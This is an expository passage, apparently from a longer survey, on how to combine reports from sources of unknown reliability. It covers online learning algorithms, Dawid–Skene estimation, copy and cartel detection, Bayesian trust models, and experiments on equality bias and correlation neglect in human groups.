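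*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* objects that this result relies on instruments that are either perfect or completely random. Real instruments can also be biased, so a long run of identical results may be a sign of bias, just as unanimous witnesses may indicate a biased line-up.

### Sources that change or mislead

A track record is useful only if the future resembles the past. A source can deteriorate, or answer honestly until it has enough influence and then lie. Some algorithms have guarantees that hold for any sequence of reports and answers, including one that an opponent chooses, but these algorithms must receive the correct answer after each question.

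The weighted majority algorithm gives every source an initial weight of 1 and follows the side with more total weight. After each question, if a source was wrong, the algorithm multiplies its weight by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Bayesian prior), so a source that has made $m$ mistakes has weight $\beta^m$.

The guarantee follows from tracking the total weight. Suppose $\beta=\tfrac12$ and there are $N$ sources. Whenever the agent errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after $M$ mistakes by the agent the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. It is also at least $(1/2)^m$, the weight of the best source, which has made $m$ mistakes. Combining the two gives

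$$M\le\frac{m+\log_2N}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx2.41\,(m+\log_2N).$$

If the best of five sources makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions, the agent makes at most 246, however the other sources behave. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) show that replacing $\beta^m$ with sums of binomial coefficients improves the worst-case bound. Still, no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best source. If one source always says yes and another always says no, an opponent who can predict the agent's answers can make all of them wrong, but one of the two sources will be right at least half the time.

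Hedge avoids this by choosing a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It can also handle mistakes of different sizes. If source $i$'s report causes a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the agent adjusts. Over $T$ questions, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the best source's by at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$. The best choice of $\eta$ reduces this to

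$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With five sources and 1,000 questions, the excess is at most 28.4. If the best source makes 100 mistakes, the agent should expect no more than about 128. The opponent may know all the weights, but not which source the agent will pick on the current question.

These guarantees compare the agent with the best single source, which may be poor. Combining sources can do much better than following any one of them. Suppose 101 independent sources each have reliability 0.6. Their majority would make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 questions, but an agent that made 400 would still satisfy the guarantee. If the agent treats the majority vote as an additional source, the guarantee compares it with the majority too, and the bound barely changes.

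The five-source problem shows a similar loss. Log-odds weights would lead to about 73 mistakes in 1,000 questions, while Hedge makes about 100 because it mostly follows one of the two good sources. Hedge reduces a source's weight each time that source makes a mistake, so the weaker sources soon have no influence, even though their votes could help settle disagreements between the good ones.

The best source over the whole period may also be much worse than the best source at any given time. Suppose source A is always right for 500 questions and then always wrong for the next 500, while source B does the reverse. Each makes 500 mistakes. By the halfway point, a weighted majority agent with $\beta=\tfrac12$ has reduced B's weight so much that it follows A for the rest of the period and makes about 500 mistakes. Variants that don't let any weight fall too low recover faster. If B always keeps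 at least 1% of the total weight, its weight overtakes A's after A has made seven mistakes.

A bound on the number of mistakes also does not prevent a single disastrous one. A deceptive source can answer a thousand trivial questions correctly and lie about the one that matters. Hedge can account for stakes by assigning larger losses to important mistakes, but the largest possible loss must then count as 1. The permitted excess of 28.4 would therefore equal the loss from more than 28 of the most serious mistakes.

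Negative weights give sources another way to mislead the agent. Bai and colleagues prefer to ignore sources that seem worse than chance, because a malicious source with a negative weight could push the agent towards the wrong answer by telling the truth. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, likewise note that a source might reverse its vote if it knows its weight is negative.

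### Sources that rate one another

Without a scored record, an agent might ask some sources to rate the others. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, model this on academic conferences, where senior researchers decide how much each reviewer's opinion should count. In their model, a judge of reliability $p_J$ estimates a reviewer's reliability $p_i$ by how often the two would agree:

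$$p_Jp_i+(1-p_J)(1-p_i)=\tfrac12+2\left(p_J-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right).$$

The judge then gives the reviewer the log-odds weight for this estimate. If the judge is even slightly better than chance, every reviewer gets a weight with the right sign, and better reviewers get larger weights. A judge just above chance gives weights nearly proportional to $p_i-\tfrac12$, so they are close to the cautious weights.

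In one of their examples, five reviewers have reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule is to follow the reviewer with reliability 0.9, which gives 90% accuracy, while a simple majority gives 82%. Weights produced by a judge of reliability 0.6 would give 89.8% accuracy, although only a judge of reliability above 0.962 would reproduce the best rule exactly.

The model assumes that the judge knows exactly how often each reviewer would agree with it. In practice, the judge would have to estimate this from shared questions. A judge of reliability 0.6 would agree with a 0.9 reviewer 58% of the time and with a 0.6 reviewer 52% of the time, so it would need roughly 500 shared questions to tell them apart with confidence. A judge of reliability 0.51 would need roughly 50,000. The next section covers simulations without an answer key, which deal with this problem more directly.

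Abramowitz and colleagues simulated panels in which judges and reviewers came from the same population. When reliabilities were spread evenly between about 0.5 and 1, one judge raised the accuracy of five reviewers from 89.7% to 93.6%, and ten judges raised it to 93.7%. More judges add little because every imperfect judge in this model rates reviewers closer to chance than they really are, and averaging such ratings can't correct that. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that averaging would give the best weights if the judges' errors cancelled out, but they admit it isn't clear when to expect this.

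Turning a reviewer into a judge also removes a vote from the panel. When reliabilities were spread evenly over a range that included values below one half, this lowered accuracy in almost all cases, because a judge worse than chance gives good reviewers negative weights and bad ones positive weights. When reliabilities followed a bell curve, one judge usually helped if the average was moderate, but not if it was 0.8 or higher.

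Abramowitz and Mattei also describe an earlier proposal in which all the experts rate one another and high ratings count for more when they come from highly rated experts. The weights are an eigenvector of the table of ratings, and Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way. DeGroot's averaging model sets its members' long-run influence in the same way, so in both schemes members could gain influence by rating themselves highly.

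## Models and simulations of judging sources without an answer key

An agent that never learns the right answers can still compare its sources' reports with each other or with what it already believes. Researchers have built models of both methods.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true response. In its model, every question has a hidden true answer, and each source has a table showing how likely it is to give each report for each true answer. The model assumes that, given the true answer, sources make errors independently of one another. With two possible answers, the table reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity. If these are equal, one number is enough, and *A Technical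 Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls this the one-coin version.

The agent starts with a guess about the answers or the reliabilities and then alternates between two steps:

1. It treats its reliability estimates as correct and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is on every question.
2. It treats those probabilities as correct and scores the sources against them. If "yes" is 80% likely, a source that said yes gets 0.8 of a correct answer.

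It stops when the estimates settle down. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

Suppose three independent sources have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent has a very long list of their past reports. If it begins by treating the majority's answers as correct, it scores the sources at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. The weakest source scores too high because its own vote helps to determine the majority. The next round gives 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63, and later rounds slowly approach the true values, using a method that Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure".

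Iterative fitting is less certain to work well with real data. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, note that each round improves the model's fit to the reports, but that the process often stops at a local optimum, a solution better than those close to it but not necessarily the best overall. Starting from the majority vote can lead to a poor solution.

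For three sources, simple algebra gives the same answer without a loop. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, rescale reliability as $\theta_i=2p_i-1$, which is 0 for a source at chance and 1 for a perfect one. Let $C_{ij}$ be how often sources $i$ and $j$ agree minus how often they disagree. If errors are independent and each source is equally good at recognizing both answers, then

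$$C_{ij}=\theta_i\theta_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_1^2=\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}.$$

| Pair | Agree | $C_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 56% | 0.12 |

The agent sees only the agreement rates. From these it calculates $\theta_1^2=0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$, so $\theta_1=0.8$ and the first source's reliability is 0.9.

The method needs at least three sources. With only two, a 74% agreement rate fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 0.98 and 0.75. To estimate the first source's reliability as precisely as it could with an answer key, the agent needs about 26 times as many questions, mainly because the other two sources agree only slightly more often than chance. Bonald and Combes prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a large increase of this kind in the number of questions. Halving every source's edge over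 chance requires roughly sixteen times as many questions.

### Why most sources must beat chance

Sources with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with each other as often as the three above. On a yes-or-no question, a group that is usually right and its mirror image that is usually wrong produce the same patterns of agreement, so the agent cannot tell them apart, however much data it has, without an outside assumption. Bonald and Combes assume that average reliability is above one half, while Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources beat chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024) builds such an assumption into its version of the loop by drawing every starting accuracy from between 0.5 and 1.

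A small answer key can replace the assumption. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene loop to combine two language-model classifiers, although agreement alone would require three. It started the loop from 400 items that people had labelled.

### When sources copy each other

Now suppose the first source still has a reliability of 0.9, but the second and third are identical copies with a reliability of 0.6. The copies always agree, so $C_{23}=1$, while each agrees with the first source 58% of the time, so $C_{12}=C_{13}=0.16$. The same formula gives

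$$\theta_1^2=\frac{0.16\times0.16}{1}=0.0256,\qquad \theta_2^2=\frac{0.16\times1}{0.16}=1.$$

The agent concludes that the copies are perfectly reliable and that the best source has a reliability of 0.58. It follows the copies and is right 60% of the time, when it could have been right 90%. A majority vote would be no more accurate, but it would not leave the agent certain of its answers.

Partial copying is enough to reverse the ranking. If the third source copies the second on half the questions and answers independently on the rest, the agent rates both at about 0.86 and the best source at about 0.61.

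An agent with only three sources can't detect this, because three agreement rates can determine three reliabilities whether or not the errors are independent. With a fourth source, the agent can check whether $C_{12}C_{34}$, $C_{13}C_{24}$ and $C_{14}C_{23}$ are equal, as they must be if all four sources are independent. When the fourth source has reliability 0.7 and is added to the example with the copies, the first two products are 0.013 and the third is 0.32, so the four can't all be independent. But the agent still can't tell which sources share errors. The second and third may be copies, or they may both be perfect while the first and fourth share errors. Adding more independent sources would make the second explanation less plausible, since they would all have to share errors too.

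*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents methods for detecting strongly dependent sources without an answer key. Jaffe and colleagues warn that methods assuming independence can perform far below the best possible when sources are dependent. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), Gao and Zhou proved that a version of the Dawid–Skene loop converges, but they also note that majority voting is more robust when the model is wrong.

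Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared answers in general. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and a question has fifty equally likely wrong answers. Independent sources give the same wrong answer only 0.08% of the time, while a source and its copy do so 20% of the time, or 250 times as often. The source and its copy share a correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 64% for independent sources, which is only 1.25 times as often. On a yes-or-no question, copying makes a shared mistake only five times as likely.

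*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) describes a loop that repeatedly estimates who copies whom, which answers are true and how accurate each source is. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that detecting copying through shared mistakes doesn't work well when the copied source is good, because it makes few mistakes. The loop also has to estimate which shared answers are mistakes, and if enough sources copy the same error, it can label that error as true.

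### Small groups that act together

Parisi and colleagues studied deliberate coordination among sources. Their method weights each source by its entry in the leading eigenvector of the sources' covariance matrix. When errors are independent, these entries are proportional to $\theta_i$, so the weights resemble the cautious weights for short track records. In simulations with 100 sources and 600 questions, the source with the largest entry was the most accurate at least 80% of the time, even when 33 of the sources belonged to a cartel that followed its own set of answers.

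If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth, the method ignores the cartel in the long run as long as the honest sources have the larger sum of $\theta_i^2$. For cartel members, $\theta_i$ measures how closely they follow the cartel's answers. Parisi and colleagues conclude that their method is more robust against small cartels than majority voting is, and in their simulations it gave nearly perfect answers with a cartel of 20%.

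However, the condition depends on how tightly the cartel coordinates as well as on its size. An honest source of reliability 0.7 adds 0.16 to its side's sum, while a cartel member that always follows the cartel's answers adds 1. Four such members, which an attacker could create by running four copies of a program, therefore outweigh twenty honest sources by 4 to 3.2. The agent would give all the weight to the cartel and be right half the time. With equal votes, the majority would still be right about 91% of the time.

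### Medical tests with no perfect reference

Medical researchers often have to estimate a test's accuracy without a perfect test to compare it with. They use latent class models, which are close relatives of the Dawid–Skene model, and face the same problem with shared errors. Several tests may all miss mild cases or react to the same unrelated infection.

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 people who each took five tests, four of them similar. When the four similar tests shared errors, a model that assumed the tests erred independently gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and its 95% intervals contained the true values too rarely. Models that allowed for shared errors lost little precision even when there were none. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing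 for shared errors by default.

That advice depends on knowing which tests share errors. The models behind it assumed that the fifth test was independent of the other four and that whatever those four shared affected them equally. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that adding terms for shared errors can leave more unknowns than the data can determine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that analysts should ideally specify in advance which tests are dependent, based on how the tests work. An agent can do something similar by finding out which of its sources use the same program or data.

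### Judging a source by what the agent believes

An agent with only one source can't compare it with others, but it may already have an opinion about what the source reports. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes outcome-based updating, in which the agent scores a source against known results, from expectation-based updating, in which it judges the source by how well a report fits the agent's current beliefs. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of a woman who doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim that they do. She should become a little less sure of her view and also think the acquaintance less reliable. The paper cites experiments from *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues,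 2018) as evidence that people do something like this.

Two models make the idea precise, and they differ in what they count as an unreliable source. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, published in 2003, a source is either perfect or a randomizer that says yes with a fixed probability $a$, whatever the truth. If the agent thinks a claim has probability $h$ and the source has probability $r$ of being perfect, then after the source affirms the claim,

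$$P(\text{perfect}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}.$$

In Erik Olsson's 2011 model, the agent spreads its trust over every reliability from 0 to 1. A source may be good, mediocre, random or a consistent liar whose reports are evidence for the opposite. If a source says yes, no and yes about the same claim, the agent can conclude that the source is fairly reliable and made one mistake. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a perfect source never contradicts itself, so an agent that considers the three reports together must conclude that the source is random and return to its original opinion.

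A simplified case with two possible reliabilities shows how an update works. An agent is 90% sure of a claim and hears a source deny it. The source is equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.5. A good source would deny the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a poor one with probability 0.5. The probability that the source is the good one therefore falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.18}{0.5\times0.18+0.5\times0.5}\approx26\%.$$

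The agent's confidence in the claim also falls, from 90% to 79%. If the two possibilities were a perfect source and a coin flip, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the probability that the source is perfect would fall to 17% and confidence in the claim would fall to 75%.

### Joint and separate updates

After the denial, the agent's two conclusions depend on each other. If the claim is true, there is only a 17% chance that the source is good, but if the claim is false, the chance is 64%. A full Bayesian agent keeps track of all four combinations of claim and source. A simpler agent stores just the two totals, 79% and 26%, and treats them as independent when the next report arrives. The difference grows as the source repeats its denial:

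| Denials in a row | Joint: claim true | Joint: source good | Separate: claim true | Separate: source good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 26% | 79% | 26% |
| 2 | 69% | 26% | 72% | 16% |
| 5 | 31% | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| 10 | 2% | 97% | 47% | 5% |

The joint agent ends up trusting the source and dropping the claim, for the same reason that repeated positives from one instrument can be a sign that it works. The separate agent marks the source down for each early denial and never recognizes its consistency. (The joint calculation again assumes that each report is a fresh attempt at the question.)

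Separate storage also makes the result depend on the order of reports. If the source affirms the claim once and denies it once, the joint agent returns to 90% in either order. The separate agent ends at 88% if the denial comes second and 86% if it comes first.

Merdes and colleagues explain that researchers have usually applied Bovens and Hartmann's model jointly and Olsson's separately, partly because Olsson used his to simulate large networks, where joint calculations become impractical. They accept that only the joint version is correct by Bayesian standards, but doubt that the agent really learns how reliable a source is, because it would reach the same belief if it processed all the reports at once using its original trust in the source.

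This objection seems too strong as a general claim, because the joint agent in the table does learn from the source's consistency. But Merdes and colleagues are right that an agent's initial assumptions about reliability can still affect its beliefs after many reports. If an agent thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or to be a liar that is wrong as often as a reliable source is right, even a thousand identical reports about one claim won't change its belief in that claim.

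### Testing the models in simulations

Hahn and colleagues used simulations to measure how much accuracy an agent loses when it doesn't know how reliable its source is. According to Merdes and colleagues, one source gave an agent ten reports about a single claim. The source's true reliability and the share of runs in which the claim was true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each of the 441 combinations. One type of agent began with trust of about two thirds and updated it by Olsson's rule, storing trust and belief separately. A second kept its trust fixed at about two thirds, and a third knew the source's true reliability. Merdes and colleagues added an agent that used a separate-update version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

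They scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth. An agent that stays at 50% scores 0.25, and one that is certain of the wrong answer scores 1. For the two agents that never change their trust, one can calculate the expected scores exactly when they start with no opinion about the claim:

| True reliability | Error with trust fixed at two thirds | Error with reliability known |
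|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |

Misjudging the reliability of a reasonably good source does little harm. Trusting a source that gives random answers is worse than ignoring it, and trusting one that consistently lies does severe harm.

Updating trust barely helped, and when the agents started with no opinion about the claim, both kinds of updating agent were about as accurate as the one with fixed trust. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) adds that Olsson's agents did slightly worse than fixed-trust agents when the source's accuracy was well above chance. None of the agents that had to estimate reliability could detect a lying source, although Olsson's model explicitly allows for lying sources.

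An agent that starts with no opinion and trust of 0.67 in a source can't judge the first report, so its trust stays at 0.67 while its belief in whatever the source said rises to 67%. A second identical report agrees with that belief, so trust rises to 0.70 and belief to 80%. A consistent liar therefore gains trust just as a perfect source does. Starting from neutral trust doesn't solve the problem, because an Olsson agent with average trust of 0.5 learns nothing from the source's reports.

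Hahn and colleagues also tested agents that knew how often claims of this kind are true. With this knowledge, Olsson's agents estimated reliability much more accurately, especially when claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. When the source was worse than chance, their errors were smaller than those of fixed-trust agents but often still large.

The same knowledge did harm when a reliable source reported something unusual. Suppose only 5% of such claims are true, and a source repeatedly reports one that is. After one report, an Olsson agent's belief rises from 5% to 9.5%, but its trust in the source drops from 0.67 to 0.52. A second report raises its belief to only 10.4% and lowers its trust to 0.43. The agent now considers the source worse than chance, so a third true report lowers its belief to 8.1%. An agent that kept its trust at 0.67 would be 98% sure after ten such reports.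 This kind of error explains why, when sources were reliable and claims were very rare or very common, Olsson agents that knew how common such claims were did worse than fixed-trust agents and even Olsson agents that didn't know. Merdes and colleagues found that in these cases the updating agents practically ignored the evidence.

Von Sydow and colleagues then put fifty agents in a network where they could share their opinions. With evidence of reliability 0.66, agents that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the updating agents split into lasting camps. Each camp judged the other to be less reliable than chance, so it treated the other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The agents were only applying Olsson's rule and had no biased motives.

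*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), a summary published with the simulation code, reports that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither Bovens and Hartmann's model nor Olsson's solves the basic problem of judging a source with no record of past success. They doubt that adding a liar to Bovens and Hartmann's model would help much, since Olsson's model includes liars and still cannot reliably detect them.

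### Merging reports with no reliability information

Some agents have no useful record, agreement or prior belief to work from. In *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, Liberatore (2022) argues that such an agent shouldn't assume its sources are equally reliable, because equal reliability is a substantive claim about them.

In Liberatore's example, two sources grade three scenarios from 0 (most plausible) to 3 (least plausible). The agent multiplies each grade by the source's weight, adds the results for each scenario and chooses the scenario with the lowest total.

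| Scenario | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total, equal weights | Total, source 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses B. If it then learns that source 1 is twice as reliable, B and C tie, and it can no longer choose between them. Liberatore finds it odd that learning more about the sources leaves the agent knowing less about the world, and blames the assumption of equal weights.

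Under Liberatore's rule, the agent considers every possible set of positive weights for the sources. It finds the scenarios that are best under at least one set and accepts only what is true in all of them. A is best if source 2 has at least twice the weight of source 1, C is best if source 1 has at least twice the weight of source 2, and B is best in between. The agent therefore accepts only what A, B and C have in common. It can still reject a scenario that both sources grade 2, because B is better under any positive weights.

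Under this rule, repeating a source gives it no extra influence. A majority gets no extra weight either, because a lone dissenter might be more reliable than everyone else combined. Liberatore shows that the number of agreeing sources matters again once the agent can put an upper limit on how much more reliable one source could be than another.

On yes-or-no questions, the protection against copies leaves the agent without an answer whenever any of its sources disagree. In the five-source problem, it would answer only about 18% of questions, though 99.6% of those answers would be right. If it knew only that its sources were independent and better than chance, it could answer every question by majority vote, with the usual 87.7% accuracy.

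## Laboratory experiments on how people weight each other

People deciding something together rarely know each other's reliabilities, but they can tell each other how sure they feel. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how much this helps. Pairs of participants saw two displays of six striped patches, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately decided which display contained it, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

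The researchers measured each person's sensitivity by how sharply their answers changed as the contrast difference grew. They did the same for the pair's joint answers and compared the results with four models of what partners might tell each other.

In the model that fitted best, partners share only their confidence. Suppose the true contrast difference is $d$, and person $i$ perceives it as $x_i$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$. That person's confidence depends on $x_i/\sigma_i$. The pair adds up the two confidences, counting one display as positive and the other as negative, so in a disagreement the more confident person wins. The sum has a mean of $d(1/\sigma_1+1/\sigma_2)$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. Sensitivity $s_i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i$, so

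$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than $\sqrt2-1$ times the stronger member's, or about 41% of it. The best rule would divide each perception by $\sigma_i^2$, as inverse-variance weighting does, but the partners can't do this if they know only the ratio $x_i/\sigma_i$. As *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains, someone who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't separate what the other person saw from how well they see.

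The table gives the pair's predicted sensitivity when the better member's is 1.

| What the pair does | Equal partners | Weaker partner at 0.5 | Weaker partner at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin when they disagree | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shares confidence | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Shares perception and its noise separately | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

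In the first experiment, with fifteen pairs of fairly similar ability, the pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, both displays or neither, varying this at random from trial to trial. The eleven pairs still outperformed their better members when both partners had the same amount of noise. When only one partner had noise, the pairs did no better on average than the better member. In most cases where the weaker partner's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger's, the pair did worse than the better member alone, as the model predicts.

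Two further experiments tested talking and feedback separately. In one, fourteen pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better members. In the other, eleven other pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they beat their better members. This makes sense on a two-option question, because a pair can use a track record only to decide whom to follow, while confidence can show when the usually weaker partner has seen something.

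People in a discussion seem to do more than follow the more confident person. *Does interaction matter?* found that following the more confident partner was as accurate as discussion when partners were nearly equally reliable, but less accurate when they were not, because people who talked also considered how credible their partner's confidence was. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and so did worse together than alone.

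### Equality bias

Partners who know which of them is better could correct for it. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) studied whether they do, using a similar task. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs for 256 trials. When partners disagreed, one of them, picked at random, made the final decision.

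| Who decided | Partner was right | Sided with partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | About 30% of disagreements | Over 40% |
| Weaker member | About 70% of disagreements | About 50% |

Both deviated from the ideal towards equality. Medical Xpress treats 30% as the ideal rate for the better member to give way, but that is only a rough benchmark. It would be exactly right for someone who could identify the disagreements in which the partner was correct, whereas someone with no such clue should never give way. A better member who gave way at random in 40% of disagreements would be right in 54% of them, compared with 70% for never giving way. The participants were somewhere in between, because they knew how confident they felt on each trial.

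The bias persisted when the researchers showed both partners how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct decisions. They found no significant differences between the three countries. Medical Xpress calls the bias a seemingly universal human trait, but 49 pairs of men are weak evidence for that claim.

Giving everyone an equal say makes sense when nobody knows who is better. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that ability is hard to assess without earlier interaction or immediate feedback, and in the five-source problem equal votes beat weights estimated from three past questions. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the pairs who could see each other's scores. After twenty disagreements, a member who is right in 70% of them has about a 95% chance of being ahead, and these pairs had 256 trials. The design doesn't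 rule out that people bring a habit to the laboratory that serves them well in groups where nobody keeps score.

It also doesn't rule out motives other than accuracy. Bahador Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for errors, or to avoid excluding a partner or being excluded. A laboratory payment may not be enough to outweigh that. (Equality bias isn't what philosophers mean by the equal weight view, which would tell the weaker member to side with the better one.)

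People don't always give others an equal say, though. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) had two people learn relevant information independently and share it before making private decisions. Across three experiments, people were substantially less sensitive to what the other person had found than to equally relevant information they had found themselves. This held even when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly, and when participants saw it themselves, so poor communication can't explain it. Unlike in Mahmoodi and colleagues' task, nobody had to share a decision, which would remove some of the social reasons for giving a partner an equal say.

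### Averaging or choosing

Two people who disagree about a number can also average their estimates. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared averaging with other ways of using a second opinion, on questions such as the distance between two cities. According to Minson and colleagues (2011), Soll and Larrick showed that averaging helps most when the two estimates bracket the truth, meaning that one is too high and the other too low.

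Suppose two cities are 500 km apart. Estimates of 450 and 600 km average to 525, which is closer than either, but estimates of 550 and 600 km average to 575, which is further off than 550. On any single question, the average beats the better estimate only if the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If both fall on the same side, the error of the average is halfway between the two errors, so picking one of the estimates at random would do equally well in the long run.

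If two judges' errors are independent and average zero, averaging their estimates gives a lower mean squared error than always using the better judge, as long as the weaker judge's typical error is less than √3 (about 1.73) times the better judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.30.

Choosing also requires knowing who is better. For the thermometers with typical errors of 1 and 2 degrees, always choosing the better one beats averaging. But an agent that has to guess which one is better must be right about 92% of the time for choosing to beat averaging. Averaging is therefore safer when judges have similar ability or their rank is uncertain, and choosing is better when one judge is clearly and reliably more accurate.

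The subject of the estimate also matters. Minson and colleagues point out that common knowledge limits errors on familiar questions, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, while errors on unfamiliar ones can be large. They also note that people estimating what others think tend to overestimate how many share their own view. Two people with the same opinion will then often err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates won't help much.

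### Counting the same signal twice

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people notice that reports overlap. They paid participants for accurate estimates of how many items were in an imaginary container. According to their 2013 working paper, four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports from intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with another computer's.

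In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone can undo the averaging, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives back the 9. The best estimate is therefore 7.75 for both groups. A participant who simply averages the four reports gets 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% and the others 12.5% each. Four independent estimates combined like this are worth only about 2.3. (The true number in this round happened to be 10, so the mistake would have paid off.)

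The researchers scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. Enke and Zimmermann report these medians:

| Version | People per group | Overlapping reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Triple stakes | 47 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Prior information and an extra intermediary | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Less complex problem | 47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
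| Trading in a market | 144 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

In the baseline version, people with overlapping reports earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 for the others, and their estimates didn't improve over the ten rounds. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of people to the baseline and triple-stakes data, about 17% corrected almost completely, while the rest had an average score of 0.79. In the market version, prices were too high when A's estimate was high relative to the others and too low when it was low, so trading didn't remove the error.

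The working paper attributed the mistake to limited understanding, partly because people with lower cognitive ability made it more often. The later article emphasizes attention more. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the necessary calculations but approached the problem the wrong way, and that drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying signals had large effects. The median of zero in the less complex version fits this explanation, since people there mostly made the correction without help.

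People also make this error on social media. Huang, Jiang and Lu (2025), in *Correlation Neglect on Social Media*, exposed Chinese college students to redundant negative posts about civil service jobs on Weibo. The students' views of these jobs became 0.16 standard deviations more negative than a control group's, and they were 11% less likely to register for the civil service exams.

Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, show that people who neglect the correlation between reports may not overvalue them if they also think the reports are more precise than they are. A researcher therefore can't measure correlation neglect just by checking whether people overvalue correlated reports.

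### When agreement is a bad sign

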